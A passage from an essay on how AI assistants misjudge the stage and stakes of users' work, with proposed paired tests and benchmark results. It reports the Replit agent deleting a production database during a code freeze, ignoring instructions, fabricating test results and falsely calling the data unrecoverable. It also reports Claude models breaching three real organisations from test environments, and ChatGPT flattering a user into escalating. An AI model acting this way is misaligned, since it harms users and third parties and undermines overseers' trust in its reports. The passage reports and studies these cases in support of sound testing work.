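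Of the 14 people who tried CoWriter, 11 preferred it for future writing and one preferred an ordinary chat system that used the same model. The ordinary system lacked the monitor, the log, the reviewer and most of the main assistant's instructions, so the result can't show how much the monitor contributed. Also, nobody in the study was about to use a document dangerously.

### Memory and instructions that have gone stale

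An assistant that remembers earlier conversations can carry an old reading of the research stage into a new one. Toner points out that a new ChatGPT chat is "actually not fresh" when the system draws on earlier ones. OpenAI had added this kind of memory shortly before Brooks asked about pi. DT Next dates the addition to February 2025, and Milton dates it to April. Adler's advice to start a new chat would therefore work better with memory switched off.

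Suppose a project has a 30% chance each month (an invented figure) of moving beyond the exploring stage and never goes back. A stored note that the researcher is "exploring dosing by weight" would have a 70% chance of still being right after one month, but only about a 12% chance (0.7⁶) after six. An assistant that relied on the note at that point would usually misread the project's stage, even though the note was accurate when it was written.

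Custom instructions can last even longer, because people set them once and forget them. A student who wrote "Keep it informal, I'm only learning" may be working on a ward two years later. The mistake becomes apparent when the assistant refers to plans she has dropped or answers her as if she were still a student. Dating stored notes would help, as would a rule that the assistant can use old notes to set the tone of a review but must still check doses.

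### Stage judged too late

An assistant may mistake early work for finished work if the researcher has had an AI system turn three rough thoughts into a polished methods section, or has left a strict review mode on from the day before. The assistant then corrects details of work she hasn't decided to keep. She may reply that she is only thinking aloud, or she may stop sharing ideas, which leaves the assistant with no sign of its mistake.

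The CoWriter study suggests that ordinary assistants tend to favor local revision over planning. Participants started each blog post from nothing, yet 54% of the ordinary system's turns that involved a writing activity were local reviewing and revising, compared with 29% for CoWriter. The ordinary system reliably took part only in drafting and local review. With 14 participants, CoWriter brought up goal setting in 12 more sessions than the ordinary system did, outlining in eight more, and brainstorming in six more. Some participants may have wanted mostly revision, so the difference may not all be error. But an assistant that isn't told to discuss goals may start working on the text without doing so.

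The harm from mistaking a brainstorm for a finished paper depends partly on how criticism affects new ideas. The advertising executive Alex Osborn popularised the traditional rule for brainstorming in the 1950s. It forbids criticism while a group is producing ideas, because people who fear judgement may not share theirs. On that view, an assistant that criticises a brainstorm as if it were a finished paper could stop the researcher before she reaches her best idea.

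Charlan Nemeth and colleagues tested the rule in an experiment published in 2004. They told some groups to follow it and others to debate, and even criticise, one another's ideas. The groups told to debate generally produced more ideas, in both the United States and France.

If that result carries over, the harm in misreading a brainstorm comes more from criticism that isn't useful yet than from criticism in general. Such criticism takes time to read and draws attention to wording the researcher may not keep. The assistant can still mention the missing unit check with little risk of ending the conversation.

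Nemeth's result may not fully apply here. Nemeth's groups had been invited to debate and could argue back as equals, whereas the researcher did not ask for a debate and may treat an assistant's page of objections as a verdict. A count of ideas also doesn't measure their quality. A sensible compromise is to leave out objections like "The dose needs a reference," which don't suit a brainstorm, and raise one that the researcher can build on, such as "Two children of the same weight can have very different kidney function. Would you still give them the same dose?"

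If the assistant has already sent the wrong kind of review, it should drop the minor corrections and return to the idea as soon as she says the work is at an early stage. It doesn't need to apologise at length. It should keep the warning about units, which was right at either stage.

### Stakes judged too low

AI assistants often underestimate the stakes because they assume the work is separate from anything real. In a chat, an assistant may decide that a dosing script is an exercise and offer tips on variable names. An agent that makes the same assumption can cause harm through its own actions.

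In July 2025, Jason Lemkin of the software community SaaStr was using Replit's coding agent and had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. On 18 July he posted a message, reproduced by LatestLY, saying that the agent had deleted his entire database. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, the agent had been told repeatedly not to make changes, and it also fabricated test results.

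Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an "agent in development deleted data from the production database". The agent may have treated live data as part of a workspace it was free to change. SFist (2025) reports that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it responded that it had "panicked" and had ignored an instruction to show all proposed changes first. This response is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model will produce a plausible reason for almost anything it has done.

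Whatever the cause, the agent had the information it needed. The code freeze and the instruction to show changes first were both explicit, and the agent followed neither. Better inference from cues would not have helped.

Most of Masad's remedies do not rely on the agent's judgement. Replit began to separate development databases from production ones automatically, improved its system for restoring data and started work on a planning-only mode (Fortune, 2025). A hospital could similarly let an agent work on a copy of the dosing script and deny it permission to change the one used on the ward.

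In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed a year later, the people in charge were mistaken as well. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models reached the internet from, or while interacting with, test environments run with an outside partner, and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* identifies the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. All three inferred that they were still in a simulation.

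The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, but Anthropic did not find any of them until it reviewed its records between 23 and 24 July, after OpenAI had disclosed a similar problem. Anthropic suspended its cyber evaluations on the first day of the review and notified the organisations and its partner on 27 July.

PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs, which works out to about one incident for every 47,000 runs. That rarity helps explain the error, because a model that assumed every evaluation was sealed off would almost always have been right, and ordinary testing would not have corrected the assumption.

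That average is a poor guide to any particular run, though. Once a model finds something that doesn't fit a sealed test, such as a working connection to the outside world, the chance that it is affecting real systems is far higher than one in 47,000. OpenAI's rule that agents treat side effects as real is meant for this situation. But the people who run the tests also have to check that the tests are sealed, because a model can't reliably tell from the inside.

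An assistant that only reviews text can correct this misreading more easily. It can state its assumption ("I'm treating these as made-up patients") and still report the unit error. If the researcher replies that the patients are real, she already knows about the unit error.

### Stakes judged too high

Some overestimates of the stakes come from the subject or from a frightening word. Others come from context that was right for an earlier task, such as a memory that the researcher builds tools for a children's ward. The sign of an overestimate is that the assistant keeps repeating a warning after she has explained that the records are ten years old. Eventually she may skip every warning, including the one about a real error, or start describing real work as hypothetical to avoid them, which would make the assistant's next estimate worse.

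For a case like this, the correction is to warn once and then accept her explanation unless there is evidence against it. Some false alarms will remain, especially where high-stakes work is rare.

Overestimating how permanent an error is can also do harm. After deleting Lemkin's database, the Replit agent told him it couldn't be restored because every version was gone, but Fortune reports that he recovered the data. If he had believed the agent and given up, he would have lost the data permanently. An agent that isn't sure whether something can be undone should say so and help the user find out.

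In Brooks's conversation, ChatGPT exaggerated the stakes, which helped lead him to take a speculative idea to outside agencies. It falsely told him that his work had exposed a weakness in the security everyone relies on. When the agencies didn't reply, it told him he had a "moral obligation" to escalate, according to the Tech Justice Law Project complaint. ChatGPT also paid too little attention to the real harm to Brooks, who was eating and sleeping badly and whose work was suffering.

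Brooks's case complicates the argument that a small chance of great harm justifies caution. Broken encryption would have done enormous harm, so perhaps even a one in a million chance that he was right justified warning the agencies. But the earlier calculations concerned precautions that took little effort and were easy to reverse, such as adding a sentence about units or moving a file to an archive. Writing to the police under a new professional title put Brooks's reputation at risk, and he couldn't take the messages back.

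Brooks could also have checked his code-breaking claim more easily by trying to solve a puzzle whose answer someone else knew. Milton reports that an expert who replied to Brooks on 17 May sent him puzzles of this kind, but by then Brooks had already contacted the agencies. When a danger exists only if an untested claim is true, the assistant should help test the claim before it helps raise the alarm, unless the danger would arrive before the test could finish. Brooks's conversation lasted three weeks, which left plenty of time for a test.

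### The same work in different words

Writing style could push the estimate in either direction. Consider two messages with the same script attached:

- "pls check my dose thing, nurse need it tmrw"
- "Could you review this weight-based dosing algorithm before clinical deployment?"

Both writers are about to let a ward use the script, and the missing unit check is equally dangerous in both cases, because a patient could get the wrong dose. An assistant might mistake the first for a student's exercise and send a few encouraging remarks, and it might assume the second writer is an expert who must have already checked the units.

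No study described here tests whether models make these mistakes, so they are a risk rather than a finding. The risk matters because who is affected may have little to do with the quality of their work. A nurse writing in her third language can have a better script than a professor, and anyone can now ask an AI system to make a message sound professional.

The Brooks transcript is one small piece of evidence about displayed expertise. Brooks told ChatGPT early on that he hadn't finished high school. It replied with examples of people who had changed the world without formal education, including Leonardo da Vinci. A better reply would have set up a test he could understand, since he might not be able to tell a working program from a false one.

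An assistant has good reason to adapt its explanation to the reader. The nurse may want a plain sentence ("If someone types the weight in pounds, the child gets more than double the dose"), and the professor may want the line number. But the assistant should check the script just as closely for both, and advise both not to use it on the ward until someone has fixed it.

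## Testing whether an assistant reads stage and stakes correctly

A developer can check for these mistakes by giving an assistant the same draft twice and changing only what the user says about it. If the replies differ consistently, the changed sentence is the likely cause.

### A paired test

The test has four steps:

1. Collect drafts and plant a known flaw in each, such as the missing unit check in the dosing script.
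2. Write two versions of the request that differ in one sentence. For stage, one version could say "This is for dosing children, and I'm still playing with the idea" and the other "This is for dosing children, and the ward starts using it tomorrow". For stakes, keep the stage fixed and change "my students start using this tomorrow, on made-up patients" to "my nurses start using this tomorrow, on real patients".
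3. Send each version in a new conversation, in random order and with memory switched off, and collect the replies.
4. Score separately whether the reply mentions the flaw, how prominently it does so, and whether its advice suits the stage.

Designing the flaws takes the most work. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. His first set was so obvious that the models had little trouble with it, so he made the errors harder to find, partly by deleting text. The best system then caught 71 of the 100, and the seven that no system caught were all omissions. The missing unit check is also an omission, so a test that used only inserted mistakes might overstate how well an assistant would handle the dosing script.

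An edit can also leave clues that reveal it, such as a number in the abstract that no longer matches the results. *FLAWS* (2025), a set of 713 planted errors that undermine papers' main claims, lists avoiding such clues among its main difficulties.

Some drafts should have no planted flaw, because an assistant that objects to everything will find every error. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested systems on one clean copy and three flawed copies of each of 30 papers, with errors ranging from subtle to blatant. Most of the systems had a false positive rate below 10%. Litvak had no such check, and in his results the systems that caught more errors generally made more comments of every kind.

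The tester also needs to know whether the assistant can find the flaw at all. When Zubeldia and colleagues asked for a referee report in one sentence, GPT-5.5 detected 61% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 12%. A model that can't find a flaw will leave it out at every stage, and the tester could mistake this for consistency. Asking the assistant in a separate conversation to list every error in the draft helps distinguish flaws it can't find from flaws it found but left out.

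### Scoring the replies

For the dosing script, the three scores could work like this:

| Score | Full marks when she is exploring | Full marks when the ward starts tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | The reply reports the missing unit check | The same |
| Prominence | One clear line, anywhere | The opening lines |
| Advice | Discusses whether weight should set the dose | Advises against use until someone has fixed the script |

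An assistant can find a flaw but not report it. *ProReviewer* (2026) found that its AI reviewer, which keeps a log as it reads, recorded some errors in the log but left them out of the final review. If testers can see such notes, they should give a flaw that appears only there its own score.

Checking whether the assistant found each planted flaw is a better test than counting its objections. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) warns that a number in the prompt can distort how many errors a model counts, so the tester shouldn't tell the assistant how many flaws to expect.

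An AI grader can also react to the changed sentence. In *Context Over Content* (2026), an AI judge scored the same text more leniently when it was told, in one sentence, that high scores would lead to a model's release to millions of users. The grader who scores whether the reply mentions the planted flaw, and how prominently, should therefore see only the draft, the flaw and the reply. A different grader can judge the advice, since that requires knowing the stage.

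### Controls that should change nothing

The test also needs pairs in which the change has nothing to do with stage or stakes. In one version, the researcher might say she is in a good mood, say she is proud of the script, or make typos. The tone of the reply may change, but the assistant should report the same serious errors.

The reason for these controls is a finding in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). Sharma, Tong and colleagues asked five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, for feedback on arguments, poems and solutions to maths problems, then repeated each request with an added sentence such as "I really like the argument" or "I did not write the argument". GPT-4 judged whether the new feedback was more positive than the original. The assistants were more positive about the same text when users said they liked it or had written it, and more negative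 when users said they disliked it.

Without a control, a tester could mistake this kind of sycophancy for sensitivity to stage. "I've just finished this and I'm submitting tonight" conveys both a deadline and some pride. If the assistant becomes gentler, the pride may be the reason. Pride is also a weak cue that work is finished, so a tester should include it in both the exploring and the release versions.

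Later measurements suggest that the problem persists but varies greatly by subject. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found excessive praise in 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies on moral reasoning and 54% of GPT-5.4's. On chemistry questions, Claude's rate was 0.3%. Most of the praise was for the user's answer rather than the user. An assistant may therefore flatter a paper's discussion section more than its dose calculations, so a test should include both.

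The fullest measurement for proofs is *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025), which tested ten models on 504 competition problems altered into plausible but false statements. GPT-5 did best, but it accepted the false statement and argued for it 29% of the time, compared with 70% for DeepSeek-V3.1. An AI judge sorted the replies and agreed with human labels on 95% of a sample of 250.

Part of this may be inability rather than deference. On the proof problems, GPT-5 argued for the false version 21.5% of the time when it could solve the original and 47.7% when it couldn't. A paired test in which the two versions differ only by a sentence about pride can separate the two causes, because that sentence doesn't make the flaw harder to find.

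Petrov and colleagues also tried telling the models to check each problem before solving it. That helped, mainly because the models more often corrected the statement silently and solved the intended problem. Silent corrections need a separate score. An assistant could, for example, add a unit check to the dosing script without mentioning it. The researcher would then have a safer script but wouldn't know that the copy already on the ward was dangerous.

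A prompt against flattery can also go too far. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), such a prompt lowered a small Llama model's average score for positive feedback from 49% to 25%. The study treats lower scores as better. But if the score means what it did for Sharma and colleagues, the right result in a control is about 50%, which means that the user's sentence did not change the feedback. A score of 25% could mean that the model had become harsher than it was before the user said anything.

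### Controls that average out to zero

A control can have almost no effect on average but larger effects on individual drafts. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to mark the writing in four of his own documents from 0 to 10. He changed only the filename and repeated each combination 152 times. Changing "Document_from_Sergey" to "Document_from_Chen" lowered Gemini's marks by only 0.05 points on average, but it raised the mark for an exam answer by 0.24 and lowered the mark for a book extract by 0.35.

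How a document reached the model also seemed to matter. In a small additional test with one document, a filename that credited Claude raised the mark a Claude model gave it when the filename was in the prompt text, but lowered the mark slightly when the model opened an uploaded file. A hospital whose staff upload scripts should therefore test with uploads.

Irrelevant cues do not always affect an assistant's judgement. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gave two open models manuscripts with prestigious authors, obscure authors or no named authors. The author's identity did not change the scores for clean manuscripts or the models' detection of errors in flawed ones. A tester should still look at each draft separately before concluding that a cue is harmless.

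### A worked result

Suppose a tester runs 200 flawed drafts in both versions and collects one reply to each version. In this invented example, the assistant mentions the flaw in 120 replies (60%) when the user is exploring and in 170 (85%) when release is close, a difference of 25 percentage points.

If the two sets of replies came from independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be

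√(0.60 × 0.40/200 + 0.85 × 0.15/200) = 0.043.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. That is about 8 points, so the interval runs from 17 to 33.

The samples aren't independent, because the same 200 drafts appear in both. The assistant will probably mention an obvious flaw in both versions and miss an obscure one in both, and neither kind of draft contributes to the difference. Let b be the number of drafts where it mentions the flaw only when release is close, c the number where it does so only when the user is exploring, and n the number of drafts. The difference is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

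√(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n.

The same 60% and 85% can arise in several ways:

| Only when release is close (b) | Only when exploring (c) | Both | Neither | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 120 | 30 | 25 ± 6 |
| 60 | 10 | 110 | 20 | 25 ± 7 |
| 68 | 18 | 102 | 12 | 25 ± 8 |

The last row shows the result if the replies were independent. Pairing narrows the interval when the same drafts tend to succeed or fail in both versions, which is likely. It also shows the tester which drafts to read first, such as the ten in the second row where the assistant mentioned the flaw to someone with a rough idea but not to someone about to release the work.

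Pairing doesn't help if the drafts resemble one another. Suppose the 200 drafts are really 20 papers with ten different flaws each, and the results within a paper have a correlation of 0.1. The interval then widens by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.1), or about 1.4, so the 7 points in the second row become 10. Zubeldia and colleagues dealt with this by randomly resampling whole papers 2,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculating the results each time to see how much they varied.

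Some replies will also differ by chance, since a model can answer the same message differently. Sending the exploring version twice shows how often that happens. Collecting several replies per draft reduces this noise, but even ten replies to one draft don't show how the assistant would treat other drafts.

### Why a 25-point difference can be good or bad

The result shows that the assistant responds to the sentence but not that it responds well. Suppose half of the 200 flaws could injure someone and half are minor. Two assistants could both score 60% and 85%:

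| | Dangerous flaws, exploring | Minor flaws, exploring | Dangerous flaws, release | Minor flaws, release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assistant | 95 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 98 of 100 | 72 of 100 |
| Second assistant | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 85 of 100 | 85 of 100 |

The first assistant leaves out small points when the idea is at an early stage and nearly always reports dangerous flaws. The second fails to report 40 of the 100 dangerous flaws to people exploring an idea, and 15 to people about to release their work. The tester therefore has to decide beforehand which flaws an assistant should report at every stage.

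The clean drafts and the controls can also change the conclusion. If the assistant also invents more problems in clean drafts when release is close, it may just be objecting to everything. If adding "I'm nervous about this" raises mentions by 20 points, most of the 25-point difference may be a reaction to a worried tone.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026), in *ContextAdapt*, similarly argue for testing both whether a model changes its behaviour when it should (adaptation) and whether it keeps its behaviour the same when it should (invariance). They gave 12 models professional dilemmas in low-stakes and high-stakes versions. The same professional rule applied in both versions, so the right action was the same. The models chose that action 93.7% of the time when stakes were high and 83.4% when they were low.

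The average hides some large changes. In the medical honesty scenarios, Llama 3.1 70B followed the duty to be open with patients in every high-stakes reply but only 8.8% of low-stakes ones. In the medical confidentiality scenarios, by contrast, Gemma 3 27B followed the rule in 92.5% of low-stakes replies but only 30% of high-stakes ones. Both models disclosed more as the possible harm grew, whether or not the rule allowed it.

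If that carries over to research review, telling an assistant that little depends on a script could make it report less than it should. But Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi had no professionals check their scenarios, and their three AI judges agreed only modestly. The overall gap was 9 to 11 points depending on the judge, while a 78-point gap in one group of national security scenarios disappeared under one of the judges. Testers who use AI graders should recalculate their main result for each grader.

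### Other tests that vary context or stakes

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) offered models the same kind of gamble at values from $10 to $10 million. It measured the risk premium, the share of a gamble's average value that a model would give up for a guaranteed payment. For Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the premium rose from about 5% at the lowest stakes to roughly 15% at the highest. It barely changed for two smaller open models. A hospital therefore can't assume that an assistant it tested on classroom exercises will behave the same way with real patients. This result is about money, though, and a model that gambles more cautiously won't necessarily check a script more carefully.

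*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) asked models the same questions but varied the setting in which they were supposedly working. The models ranked 50 outcomes in almost the same order in every setting, with an average correlation of 0.96. But the rate at which they would trade one outcome for another depended on the setting. For the typical pair, the highest rate was about 2.5 times the lowest.

The closest evidence on stage comes from student writing. *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (2026) compared a teacher's comments with those of six models across successive drafts. As the drafts progressed, the amount of feedback changed significantly for five types of feedback in the teacher's comments, three in the best model's and none in some models'. This suggests that models adjust to the stage less than an experienced teacher does.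 However, the drafts changed between stages, so the comparison can't show whether the models were responding to the stage or to the text. No benchmark described here keeps a research draft fixed and changes only its stage.

### Deciding what the right answer was

In a paired test, the tester writes the sentence and so decides the true stage and stakes. Testing an assistant on real conversations requires another source for these, and each of the three main sources is incomplete.

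The first is the user's own report, which can be incomplete or inaccurate. The researcher may not know, for example, that a colleague has copied her script to the ward. *Authorship Drift* (2026) cites studies in which people's claims about how much of an AI-assisted text they wrote differed from their measured contribution, and a writer's account of her own process has similar limits. It helps to ask about facts ("Has anyone else run this script?") instead of labels ("Is this a draft?").

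Outside raters can notice a danger the author overlooked. But if they see only the conversation, they are missing the same information as the assistant, and they often disagree about stakes. Their labels show what a careful reader would conclude from the text, which is a fair standard for an assistant's reasoning, though the conclusion may still be false.

Later events provide evidence that doesn't rely on guesswork. *StakeBench* (2026), for instance, takes its labels from public records of people's prediction-market positions rather than from human raters. For the dosing script, the hospital's logs could show that the ward first ran it on Monday.

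Outcomes are a worse guide to stakes because dangerous work often does no harm. Suppose one weight in 500 is in pounds and the ward uses the script 100 times (invented figures again). The chance that the error never appears is (499/500)¹⁰⁰, or about 82%. A tester who judged the script by whether anyone was hurt would usually label it harmless, and would be wrong. The assistant's reply can also change the outcome. If its warning persuades the researcher to keep the script off the ward, nobody is hurt and the warning looks unnecessary.

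The best source therefore depends on the question. Logs and submission records can show when the work was released, and the author can explain what she intended at the time. People who know the field should judge the stakes by what the error could have done, without knowing its actual effects.

### OpenAI's Model Spec Evals

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's set of 596 short conversations covering 225 points in the text-based parts of its Model Spec. GPT-5 and other models helped write the conversations, and at least one researcher reviewed each.

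Every conversation has a rubric, a short note on what would count as following the Spec. In one example, a developer has told the model to reply only with a single haiku, and the user asks for three; under the rubric, only one haiku complies. To check the rubrics, OpenAI wrote sample replies, had people label them as compliant or not, and compared those labels with the verdicts each rubric produced.

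GPT-5 Thinking, given the Model Spec and the rubric, grades each reply from 1 to 7. It grades each reply five times, and the reply passes if the median score is 6 or 7. According to the instructions in OpenAI's *Model Spec Evals*, OpenAI collected 20 replies to each conversation for the published results.

| Model | Replies that followed the Spec |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
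| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the suite doesn't weight conversations by importance or by how often such situations arise. They consider comparisons between models within a section of the Spec more informative. In the section on doing the best work, GPT-5 Thinking scored almost 30 points higher than GPT-4o, one of the largest differences.

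OpenAI reports results for whole sections and gives no separate figures for expressing uncertainty or asking clarifying questions. *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, recommends that developers report results for each behaviour or explain why they haven't tested it. Outsiders can get some of the missing results themselves, since the software lets them run the tests for individual points of the Spec. But each point has fewer than three conversations on average, too few to learn much about when a model asks questions.

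OpenAI doesn't describe any items that vary the stage or stakes while keeping the task the same. The suite focuses on simple everyday requests, leaves out agents, and predates the October 2026 rewrite of the Spec. OpenAI says it also runs more targeted tests, including some on truthfulness and sycophancy.

Its method would suit a paired test, though. A developer could write two conversations around the dosing script, one for each stage, each with its own rubric. Both rubrics would require the reply to report the missing unit check, but only the release rubric would require the reply to open with it. The developer could then write a good and a bad reply for each conversation and confirm that the good one passes and the bad one fails. One of the bad replies should be a friendly discussion of dosing by weight that never mentions units, which should fail under both rubrics.
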